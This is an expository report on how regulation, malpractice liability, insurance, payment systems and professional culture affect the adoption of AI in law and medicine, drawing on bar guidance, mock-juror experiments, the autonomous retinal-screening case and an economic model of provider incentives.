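Other regulators were tightening their rules in the same months. California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but lets them use it as an assistant. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, which reads the statute as permitting research, drafting and document review as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. Ordinary law firms already use AI this way, so for them the statute mostly codifies existing practice. Arbitrators, who decide disputes privately in place of a judge, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to AI.

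A Florida Bar proposal could rule out some uses of AI agents even inside law firms. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews with witnesses before trial) or negotiate claims. A supervised agent might soon do both tasks well. A committee was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December 2026, and the bar's governors would probably take a final vote in the spring. A forecast should allow for some chance that the wording softens before then.

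Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee took a similar position in August, concluding that AI may assist with legal work but can't replace a lawyer's judgment. The committee wants a national framework in the model rules that states use as a template. If states adopted one, companies would face fewer sets of rules, but autonomous legal work might become illegal in more places at once.

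States also differ on AI therapy. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Utah was more lenient with ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers. Its 2024 agreement, which Digital Policy Alert summarises, gives the company 30 days to fix the problem if the app has conversations that require a therapist's licence.

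### Where the work goes instead

People who can't get a service from a licensed AI provider may still get something close to it. General chatbots are the easiest substitute, because users who ask about their own divorce or rash aren't practising law or medicine on anyone else. Doctronic claims more than 14 million chats, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, compared with 2,317 refill requests in the Utah pilot. The chats cover the whole country and a longer period, but Utah has about 1% of the US population, and 1% of the chats would be 140,000, about 60 times the number of refill requests. This shows how much people can use a health chatbot without getting a prescription, but it doesn't measure how much demand the law holds back, because most people who chat about their health don't need a refill.

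Developers can also avoid unauthorised-practice suits by selling only to professionals, and confidentiality rules may help them make those sales. California's new law prohibits lawyers from entering confidential client information into generative AI, which Holland & Knight thinks could rule out some consumer products. A lawyer who now pastes client emails into a cheap general chatbot might have to buy a specialised tool with stronger privacy terms.

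Work can move between states, too, though less easily in medicine than in law. In 1999 supporters of the Texas exemption warned that Texans would order legal software from elsewhere. A patient in Nevada can't get renewals from Doctronic, because the service is open only to Utah residents. The company plans to expand, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the states with sandboxes of their own. A sandbox doesn't commit a state to admitting an AI prescriber, so these states are worth watching but can't yet be counted as adopters.

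The table sets the available counts beside what a survey or census of the profession would pick up.

| Where the work goes | Available count | What the profession's own figures would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots used directly by the public | More than 14 million Doctronic chats, by its own count | Nothing, unless the user later sees a professional |
| Tools sold to professionals | 40% of respondents in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey worked in organisations using generative AI | Most of the use, if the survey asks about it |
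| Licensed firms with new owners or AI-based services | More than 100 Arizona firms, not all of them using AI | The firm's lawyers, but not how much work its software does |
| States with looser rules | 2,317 refill requests in Utah in nine months | Little or nothing in the patient's medical practice |

Official job categories make the gap worse in law. Taylor Poppe found that the 1990 census had only two legal occupations, lawyers and judges, compared with 25 in medicine. The 2018 classification has six legal occupations, but none covers people who develop legal technology. If a start-up took half the market for simple wills, the census would probably record its staff as software workers, while the number of lawyers might hardly change for years. To detect that shift, a forecaster should count the wills, for example by sampling probate files and checking how many had a lawyer involved.

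## Liability and insurance

A licensed doctor who uses an approved AI tool can still lose a malpractice suit over it. Patients who sue for malpractice usually claim negligence, which requires them to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Disputes about AI are likely to centre on the breach, which courts judge by what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same situation, known as the standard of care. Most research on AI and negligence concerns doctors, but lawyers and accountants face much the same test. Courts can also sanction lawyers for invented citations, and accountants can face penalties for faulty tax returns.

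### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined doctors' potential liability for following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization—or lack thereof* summarises their analysis. One of their examples involves a patient with ovarian cancer. According to Dai and Singh's *AI on Call* (2021), the standard treatment is 15 mg of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but some patients may need 75 mg.

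If the patient recovers, there is no injury to sue over. That leaves four combinations in which the patient is harmed:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Likely result under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose (wrong for this patient) | Follows it | Standard | Not liable |
| Standard dose (right for this patient) | Rejects it | High | Liable |
| High dose (wrong for this patient) | Follows it | High | Liable |
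| High dose (right for this patient) | Rejects it | Standard | Not liable |

A doctor who gives the standard dose is probably safe from liability even after ignoring good advice from the AI, while a doctor who gives the high dose is exposed even if the AI recommended it. The safest way for doctors to use AI is therefore to confirm what they would have done anyway, a point that Radiology Business also draws from the *JAMA* article. AI can still help in that role, for instance by catching a dosing error. But suppose it correctly identifies eight patients in a hundred who need the high dose. If their doctors always give the standard dose, those eight get no benefit, and the hospital has less reason to buy the tool.

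Dai and Singh's *Artificial Intelligence on Call* presents a mathematical model of how liability affects doctors' use of AI. According to the abstract, liability gives doctors a reason to use AI when there is little uncertainty about the treatment, even if the AI adds almost nothing. They may avoid it in harder cases, where a second opinion could be more useful. High use of a medical AI tool therefore may not mean that it changes treatment much.

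Price and colleagues expected that courts would start accepting AI advice as a doctor's defence for departing from standard care well before they started punishing doctors for ignoring such advice.

### When not using AI becomes negligent

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that malpractice law will eventually push hospitals to adopt AI. Once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, a hospital that relies on doctors alone will provide worse care than it reasonably could. If so, liability would slow adoption at first but later compel it.

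In 1928, the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* sailed without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. Tugs did not customarily carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owner negligent, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. He later proposed a test that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. If an AI check costs $5 a scan and prevents one $400,000 injury in every 10,000 scans, it prevents $40 of expected harm per scan, so skipping it would be negligent under that test.

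Courts traditionally gave doctors extra protection by letting them show, as a defense, that they had followed the custom of their profession. By 2009, almost half of US states had moved to a standard of reasonable care. Froomkin and colleagues expect strong legal pressure to adopt superior AI in those states. In the other states, they expect that pressure only after most specialists use it.

Medical precedents suggest that a new technology can take anywhere from a decade to a generation to become the standard of care. Automated defibrillators became the standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. X-rays took longer. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used them only as a matter of extreme care, and by 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence. A court can also require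 more than the profession's usual practice, as Washington's supreme court did in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) when it required a cheap glaucoma test that eye doctors did not routinely give to patients under 40. But no other court followed that decision directly, so forecasting many rulings like it would be unwise.

Legal pressure can also keep a disappointing tool in use. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve both deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Froomkin and colleagues note that later research undermined those predictions, but malpractice verdicts continued and most US births still involve a monitor.

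A legal rule protects doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession. If it covers doctors who prefer to diagnose without AI, a duty to use AI could be many years away. Froomkin and colleagues reply that the rule applies to real disagreement about which treatment is better, not to doctors who refuse to modernise. The rule's effect would then depend largely on whether expert witnesses still disagreed about the evidence. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets stricter conditions: doctors have no duty to use even an accurate system unless institutions have endorsed it and doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it.

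The clearest sign that the standard of care had changed to require AI would be an appeal court ruling that a doctor was negligent for not using it. No court appears to have ruled this way yet. Before such a ruling, a specialty's guidelines might start to require a tool they had previously only permitted, or malpractice insurers might make it a condition of cover. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) relied on simulated cases because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

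### What mock jurors think

Researchers have tested how ordinary people would judge these cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer case and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The patient was harmed in every version. A higher rating means less risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults.

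| Doctor's decision | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 |
| Followed non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 |

Under the legal analysis, a doctor who rejects non-standard advice should be safer from liability than one who follows it. But mock jurors in the 2020 study rated following the advice slightly higher, and the 2023 study found no clear difference. Both studies conclude that malpractice law may be less of a barrier to medical AI than legal scholars feared.

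Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, and the general pattern held. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, or from 1.14 standard deviations to about 0.44. The surveys used different recruitment panels and exclusion rules, so the drop isn't good evidence that attitudes changed. It does make the large 2020 effect a poor basis for a forecast.

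The 2026 paper also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated following either kind of advice at about 6, compared with 5.31 for rejecting standard advice. However, the experiment used only one cancer case, and participants, unlike real jurors, heard no expert testimony. Many malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury. The hospital in the story already used the AI routinely, so the results don't show whether buying such a system raises or lowers a hospital's risk.

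Studies of radiologists found a larger danger in disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who judged radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed:

- With no mention of AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
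- If the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did.
- If the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% did.

Telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong also helped the radiologist. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third.

Despite these figures, AI could reduce the number of cases radiologists lose, because it should reduce the number of bleeds they miss. Suppose every missed bleed led to a trial and jurors decided as the participants did. Without AI, radiologists who missed 100 bleeds would lose about 56 cases. If AI cut the misses to 75, they would lose about the same number, even if they had overruled a correct alert every time. AI that prevented more than a quarter of the misses would therefore leave them with fewer lost cases. An individual radiologist may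 still give more weight to the record of an ignored alert than to the lawsuits AI prevents.

How the radiologist works with the AI also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 study in which 282 participants considered the same case, where a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alert. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan twice gives some legal protection but takes time that the software might have saved. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had missed the abnormality too.

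Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns that radiologists now have a reason to follow AI even when they think it is wrong, which can lead to unnecessary follow-up scans. Some British family doctors have a similar worry. In the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, one feared a lawsuit for failing to order "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that by November 2026 American doctors were seeking legal protection from AI mistakes. Such a shield would make it legally safer to follow AI, but if it covered only AI's errors, a doctor who overruled a correct alert could still be held liable.

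### Correlated errors and insurance exclusions

Malpractice insurance works best if doctors make their mistakes independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. It can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update leads to a claim against every one of them. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer has none in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. It would need much larger reserves to pay for the bad year.

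Real failures would rarely be so uniform, but doctors who rely on one system can repeat its errors across more patients than any single doctor could treat. Froomkin and colleagues raise a related concern about a "diagnostic monoculture". If doctors all defer to the same system, fewer independent diagnoses remain to reveal its mistakes.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for lines that include professional liability. An optional clause doesn't show how many policies contain it, and general liability insurance usually leaves out professional errors. Doctors and lawyers therefore need to check their malpractice policies. Price and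 colleagues advised doctors to ask whether their insurer treats AI-assisted care differently, especially if the software gives little explanation for its advice.

An insurance exclusion for AI could stop a small practice from using a tool that regulators allow, since one uninsured claim might ruin the practice. A large hospital may be able to bear the risk itself or negotiate an exception. Insurers could also encourage the use of AI. Froomkin and colleagues predict that once AI is clearly better, every insurer will require its use, at least as an assistant.

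### The case of autonomous retinal screening

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is an autonomous product for which the developer accepts liability. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's result determines whether the patient is referred to an eye specialist. No physician reviews the images at the clinic.

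The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, in a trial of 900 patients, the system caught 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 with the disease, it would miss about 26 and send about 74 healthy people to a specialist.

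The manufacturer agrees by contract to take on liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians, and it carries malpractice insurance for the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Manufacturers can offer it more easily for a product with one narrow task and a known error rate than for a chatbot that answers any medical question. The indemnity doesn't prevent a patient from suing the clinic, and it is worth only as much as the manufacturer and its insurer can pay.

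Other gatekeepers gave their approval over the next few years. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association's standards of care supported autonomous AI for the retinal exam from 2020. The body that runs a widely used set of quality measures for health plans also agreed to count AI exams. In 2021, four years after the trial ended, the system got its own billing code, 92229, which Medicare and other insurers can use to pay for autonomous screening.

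In a randomised trial, the technology also increased screening and follow-up among young people with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). The paper lists the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, among its authors' affiliations.

Even so, few patients had an AI exam. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis covering 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. The billing code did not exist for the first two of those years, and use may have grown since 2023. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but use could still be very low. If 1,000 clinics each screened five patients a week, they would reach 260,000 people a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly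 38 million Americans with diabetes.

Liability can't be the main explanation for such low use, because the manufacturer had already agreed to take it on. A forecaster should count an indemnity as removing one barrier. Anyone who expected AI to screen most eligible patients within five years of authorisation would have been badly wrong.

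## Payment and professional culture

A radiologist who earns a fee for each report gains from software that measures a tumour in seconds, because the report takes less time and the fee stays the same. The radiologist loses the fee if software writes and sends the report by itself. A radiology practice could therefore welcome the first product and oppose the second, even if both are equally accurate. Professionals also reject tools for reasons unrelated to money, such as pride in their own judgement or doubts about whether the tool works.

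### How support turns into opposition

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, built a mathematical model of this change of sides. It covers professionals who earn a fee for each review, meaning an interpretation with a written report. When a payer switches a case to care that uses AI, the provider's gain is:

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

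Here q is the AI's capability, B(q) is the savings the provider keeps, and x(q) is the number of paid reviews per case that AI displaces. The margin θ is the fee for one review minus the value of the professional's time. Providers support AI when s is positive and oppose it when s is negative.

As AI improves, it first mostly adds savings and later mostly removes fees. It can take measurements while it still makes mistakes, because a professional will catch them. It can replace the whole report only when it is accurate enough that nobody needs to check it.

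A small improvement in AI raises the provider's gain if the extra savings exceed the extra income lost, or B′(q) > θx′(q), where the prime marks a rate of change. The gain peaks where the two sides are equal, then falls. It drops below zero only if the income AI can eventually displace exceeds the savings AI can eventually bring. Otherwise providers keep supporting AI, though less than at the peak.

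The paper's example assumes that the difficulty of reports follows a bell curve. Φ(q) is the share of reports with difficulty below q, so at q = 0 AI can assist with half of them. To write a report alone, it needs to be one standard deviation more capable than it needs to be to assist:

B(q) = 0.25Φ(q), x(q) = Φ(q − 1), θ = 0.5

At the peak, 0.25φ(q) = 0.5φ(q − 1), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Dividing one height by the other gives e^(0.5 − q) = 2, so q = 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. If the fee is $100 a report and half of it is margin, the amounts per case are:

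| Capability (q) | Savings kept | Margin lost | Provider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 (peak) | $10.62 | $5.85 | $4.77 |
| 0.686 | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 1 | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 2 | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |
| Very high | $25.00 | $50.00 | −$25.00 |

Providers' gain peaks at about 0.048 in the paper's units and then falls towards −0.25, so the most they stand to gain is less than a fifth of what they eventually lose. They turn against AI quite early, when it can write only 38% of the reports by itself.

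### Too little adoption and too many reviews

In the model, a payer such as Medicare (the US government's health insurance for older people) or a private insurer decides in what share of cases to cover AI. Providers influence this decision through lobbying, official advisory roles and public statements. The payer also considers patients, giving their benefits a weight of λ relative to those of providers.

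Suppose first that an independent body decides how many AI cases need a professional's review. Patients would want coverage to expand until one more case brought them no benefit, but the payer stops expanding it when that benefit equals −s(q)/λ. Once providers are losing money, every improvement in AI makes s more negative, so patients miss out on increasingly valuable uses.

With the paper's illustrative parameters, the best share for patients rises from 48% of cases at q = 1 to 52% at q = 2, while actual coverage falls from 46% to 40%. For very capable AI, coverage recovers to about 46%, but the best share is 62.5%. The widening gap follows from the model's main assumptions, but the fall in coverage depends on the parameters, so it is a possibility rather than a general prediction.

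The second prediction is that a payer that also sets the review rule will require more reviews than patients would choose. Each extra review earns providers θ, but the cost to patients grows faster as more are added. The payer therefore adds θ/(λc) extra reviews per case, where c measures how fast that cost grows. In the example this is 0.5 ÷ (0.75 × 4), or one extra review for every six AI cases. At q = 2, patients would choose a paid review in about 16% of AI cases, and the payer would require one in about 33%.

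These extra reviews partly compensate providers for the fees they lose, which raises coverage by nearly three percentage points. Without a review requirement, AI might therefore not be covered at all. Forecasters of autonomous use should check whether a payer that announces AI coverage still requires a signed report.

### Assumptions and rival explanations

This is theory, without data on how providers behaved, and Fooken and colleagues say they do not attribute motives to particular decisions. But they cite evidence that providers have influence. For example, medical specialties closer to Medicare's fee-advisory committee get higher prices, and political spending by physician groups affects state laws on what other health workers may do.

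The model holds fees fixed as AI improves and assumes the regulator's approval. It also assumes that everybody knows how good the AI is, which is rarely true of a new medical product. Another doubtful assumption is that the organised providers keep the savings from AI even after it has replaced their reports, since a hospital or a software company might keep them instead. If the professionals got none of the return from cases that AI handled alone, they would turn against it at q = 0.07 instead of 0.69.

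The widening gap can also reverse. If coverage spreads quickly into complicated cases, AI may be less autonomous in the newest cases even though it has improved overall. Autonomous AI also takes little income from clinicians when it reaches people who would otherwise have gone without care, as may happen with retinal screening.

In 2020 two American radiology organisations told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported assistive AI but opposed AI interpretation without a physician's confirmation, even for normal scans. The model predicts this pattern, but the organisations argued that AI's performance could vary from site to site, which is a good reason for caution whether or not fees are at stake. Liability could also lead to the same position, as could radiologists' difficulty in combining AI's predictions with their own judgement.

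These rival explanations predict resistance wherever the evidence is weak or the legal risk is high, however doctors are paid. The payment model also predicts that doctors paid per review will resist the same tool more than salaried doctors. The paper proposes this comparison but does not carry it out.

A required review can have real medical value, and in the model only reviews beyond what that value justifies count as excess. This excess is hard to measure in practice. As a precedent, the paper cites a study of nurse anaesthetists that found no evidence of more deaths or complications after the removal of a rule requiring physicians to supervise them. A similar study of AI would require some places to drop the review requirement before others.

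### Hourly bills

Most lawyers charge by the hour. Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour* cites a 2026 Thomson Reuters Institute report that 90% of the money spent on legal services is still paid at standard hourly rates. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and AI cuts the time needed to write a contract from ten hours to four, including checking the draft, the bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200.

In its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, the New York State Bar Association told lawyers not to charge clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance, adds that lawyers may bill for checking the AI's work and that the guidelines do not amend the state's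 rules of professional conduct.

Other state bars agree on the principle. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Does AI-Charged Practice Change Ethical Billing Practices?* argues that AI has not changed the rules and that lawyers should bill an hour of work as an hour. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's bar encourages lawyers to use AI but warns them to be open about it so that they don't inflate their bills.

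When lawyers bill honestly by the hour, the client gets the savings even if AI only assists. In the provider-gain model, B is then close to zero, so the early period of support disappears and lawyers could lose money from the start. Above the Law, a legal news site, calculates that a lawyer who loses 6 to 10 hours a week at $300 an hour gives up $86,000 to $144,000 a year. This is an upper bound because it assumes the lawyer finds no other paid work for those hours. A firm with a backlog would lose nothing and could even grow without hiring.

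Lawyers can also raise their rates, but the lawyer in the example would need to charge $750 an hour to earn $3,000 from the contract. Clients may resist that rate, and the profession's rule that fees must be reasonable may not allow it. Charging for time spent on checks is easier to defend, so hourly billing gives lawyers a financial reason to favour thorough human review, on top of their duty to get the work right.

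Law firms have kept buying technology even though hourly billing appears to give them a strong incentive not to. The same Thomson Reuters Institute report found that their average technology spending grew by 9.7%, on top of record growth in 2024. Not all of this spending was on AI, and buying software doesn't prove that lawyers use it, but the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that hourly billing keeps AI out of law firms. Competition is one likely reason for the spending, since a firm that bills ten hours for a contract may lose the client to one that bills four.

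### Fixed fees and salaries

A fixed fee reverses the incentive. If the lawyer had agreed to write the contract for $3,000, the lawyer would keep all six hours that AI saved. The lawyer may then check too little, because review earns nothing extra. Fooken and colleagues get the same result for doctors who receive a fixed payment per case. The margin θ becomes negative, and providers use their influence to push the review requirement below what patients would choose.

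A shift to fixed fees would therefore speed up AI adoption in law, but forecasters should be wary of assuming that one will happen. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in 1996 that the billable hour "rewards inefficiency", and the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) notes that talk of its end was already common in the 1990s. Thirty years later, hourly billing still accounts for most legal revenue. In the survey that Above the Law discusses, 22% of lawyers expected AI to lead to wider use of flat fees and other alternatives, while 25% expected fewer billable hours per matter.

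Salaried professionals don't lose a fee when AI does part of their job. Danish hospital doctors earn a salary based on their hours, and researchers in Denmark have assessed whether AI could report normal chest X-rays autonomously to reduce radiologists' workload. A salaried radiologist may welcome a shorter queue this year but still worry that the hospital will need fewer radiologists in ten years. In-house lawyers have a more direct reason to use AI, because each contract they finish themselves is one their employer doesn't have to send to an outside firm.

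### Formulas against clinical judgement

Payment doesn't explain every case in which professionals leave a useful tool unused. Psychologists have known of one example since 1954, when Paul Meehl compared two ways to make a prediction about a person, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information informally, while in statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed formula combines it. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant comparisons, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

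Later reviews covered far more studies and reached a similar result. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a tally in which the expert was more accurate in at most 5% of those studies.

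The size of the advantage matters for adoption. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33–47% of studies. In most of the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. A psychologist who ignored the formula often lost very little accuracy, and before cheap computers, using the formula also took extra work. When accuracy is equal, the formula is still the better choice if it is cheaper, but the savings may go to the employer rather than the psychologist.

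Experts are good at gathering information and noticing what matters, but worse at combining many facts into one prediction. This suggests a division of labour where the clinician interviews the patient and a formula produces the risk estimate. Many clinicians object that a formula misses unusual cases. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor's weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't account for the professor having just broken a leg. The objection is correct, but experts who are free to overrule the formula may treat too many cases as exceptions.

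In 1986, Meehl suggested several reasons why clinicians had resisted the findings on statistical prediction, including ignorance of the research, fear of losing work to technology and a threat to their self-image. Fear of losing work is a matter of self-interest, while self-image has more to do with culture, so even Meehl, who started the debate, did not settle on one explanation. Doctors now use established risk scores to aid their own judgement, so medicine did not reject formulas altogether.

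### MYCIN

MYCIN is a standard example of a medical AI system that worked but nobody used. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules to information the doctor entered and could show the reasoning behind its recommendations. In an evaluation published in *JAMA* in 1979, eight outside specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had chosen them. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

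Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, though the result suggests that it was in the same range. Doctors never used it in routine care. Culture may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that MYCIN was inconvenient to use. A doctor had to find a terminal and type in answers to a long series of questions about a patient whose records were on paper. It was also unclear who would be liable for bad advice. Good test results are weak evidence that a system will be adopted when the test leaves out the work of using it.

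That obstacle is now much smaller because software can read an electronic record directly. Forecasters should therefore give MYCIN little weight as a base rate for today's medical AI, or at least ask how many minutes the new tool adds to each case.

### Experiments on algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on reluctance to use algorithms come from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts for them, and accurate forecasts earned them a bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. A follow-up study found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly, which is another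 advantage for assistive AI.

Not everyone is averse to algorithmic advice. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave it less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The 2019 results are compatible with the findings of aversion because the participants had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. The result for professionals is more relevant to licensed work, though it comes from national security forecasters and may not hold for doctors.

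How AI offers its help may also matter. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments with 761 and 571 people. In the first, American workers imagined preparing a client presentation with help from either a colleague or ChatGPT. Unrequested help made people feel less competent and independent than help they had asked for, and this made them less willing to accept it or to use the AI again. Even requested help was more threatening when it came from AI than from a colleague. In the second experiment, it made no clear difference whether the AI offered help or gave it without asking.

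These experiments are a weak basis for forecasting what a profession will do. Most participants were not licensed professionals, and none lost a patient or client because of a bad choice. Harari and Amir's participants only read about the AI, so that study measured intentions. The experiments also measure first reactions, while a lawyer may use the same product every day for years. They are more useful for predicting the response to a visible failure. A widely reported error could reduce use by more than the tool's overall error rate would justify.

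### What professionals said in interviews

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 Americans in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who worked closely with them. The interviews explored why people whose organisations had made AI available chose to use it regularly or not. The paper groups the answers into four factors: the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them, and the effects they expected on others, such as patients and employers.

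Several remarks fit the idea of a professional culture. One interviewee said it had become "a little shameful" for lawyers to use ChatGPT for legal work. A public-sector worker attributed a preference for writing everything personally to "a little bit of bias", perhaps from school. Another interviewee said it was valuable to be the junior lawyer who had read every document in a case. Pride in such work may partly explain lawyers' early distrust of document-review software.

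Interviewees also described practical and legal problems. They complained of tools that did not fit into their work. In jobs where people are already close to burnout, even a little extra effort can be too much. A medical researcher said that a doctor who was liable for a patient, and paid for expensive insurance as a result, would not want instructions from an algorithm unless someone else took on the liability. Some software companies have offered to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client.

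Interviewees in the study described wide use of AI to search and organise large collections of documents in law, journalism and the public sector. They said doctors seldom used similar tools, which could summarise a patient's history. This may be partly because errors are harder to spot in medicine. A public-sector worker pointed out that a wrong spreadsheet formula from an AI fails to work, whereas a doctor may not notice that a summary has left out an old allergy. Doctors also consult each other by asking questions back and forth, so a system that gives a single recommendation feels unfamiliar. Interviewees were more positive about chatbots, which allow a conversation.

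Yu and colleagues contacted 11 people in law, but only two of them were among the 16 interviewees. Nobody mentioned lawyers using AI to adapt their writing to different audiences, but with so few interviewees from law, that could easily be chance. Participants needed experience with AI, so the study probably missed the people most opposed to it. The interviews also ended in October 2024, and the paper supports its finding about doctors with a 2017 survey. The four factors make a reasonable checklist, but the study can't show how common each one is or how much it reduces AI use.

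One doctor's account suggests that attitudes can change quickly. Clinicians were not keen on AI at first but became more interested as it improved, and they were trying out a secure language model that the hospital had recently launched for all of them.

### Telling culture from self-interest and justified doubt

These explanations are hard to separate because people rarely give self-interest as their reason. A doctor who would lose income to autonomous AI may also sincerely believe that it is unsafe, so asking doctors why they object won't show which explanation is right. Doctors accept assistive AI but reject autonomous AI, but self-interest, culture and justified doubt could each produce that pattern.

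Differences in pay are more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks self-interest and justified doubt are equally likely to be the main reason radiology practices refuse an autonomous tool. The forecaster then learns that practices with salaried doctors use it for 40% of eligible scans, while those that pay per report use it for 10%. If a gap that large is three times as likely under self-interest as under doubt, the odds of self-interest move from 1:1 to 3:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

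The factor of three is a judgement, and it shouldn't be much higher without better data. Hospitals with salaried doctors may also be larger, have better computer systems or treat different patients. The evidence would be more convincing if doctors at the same practice changed their use of the tool after the practice changed how it paid them, and no new findings about the tool's accuracy had appeared.

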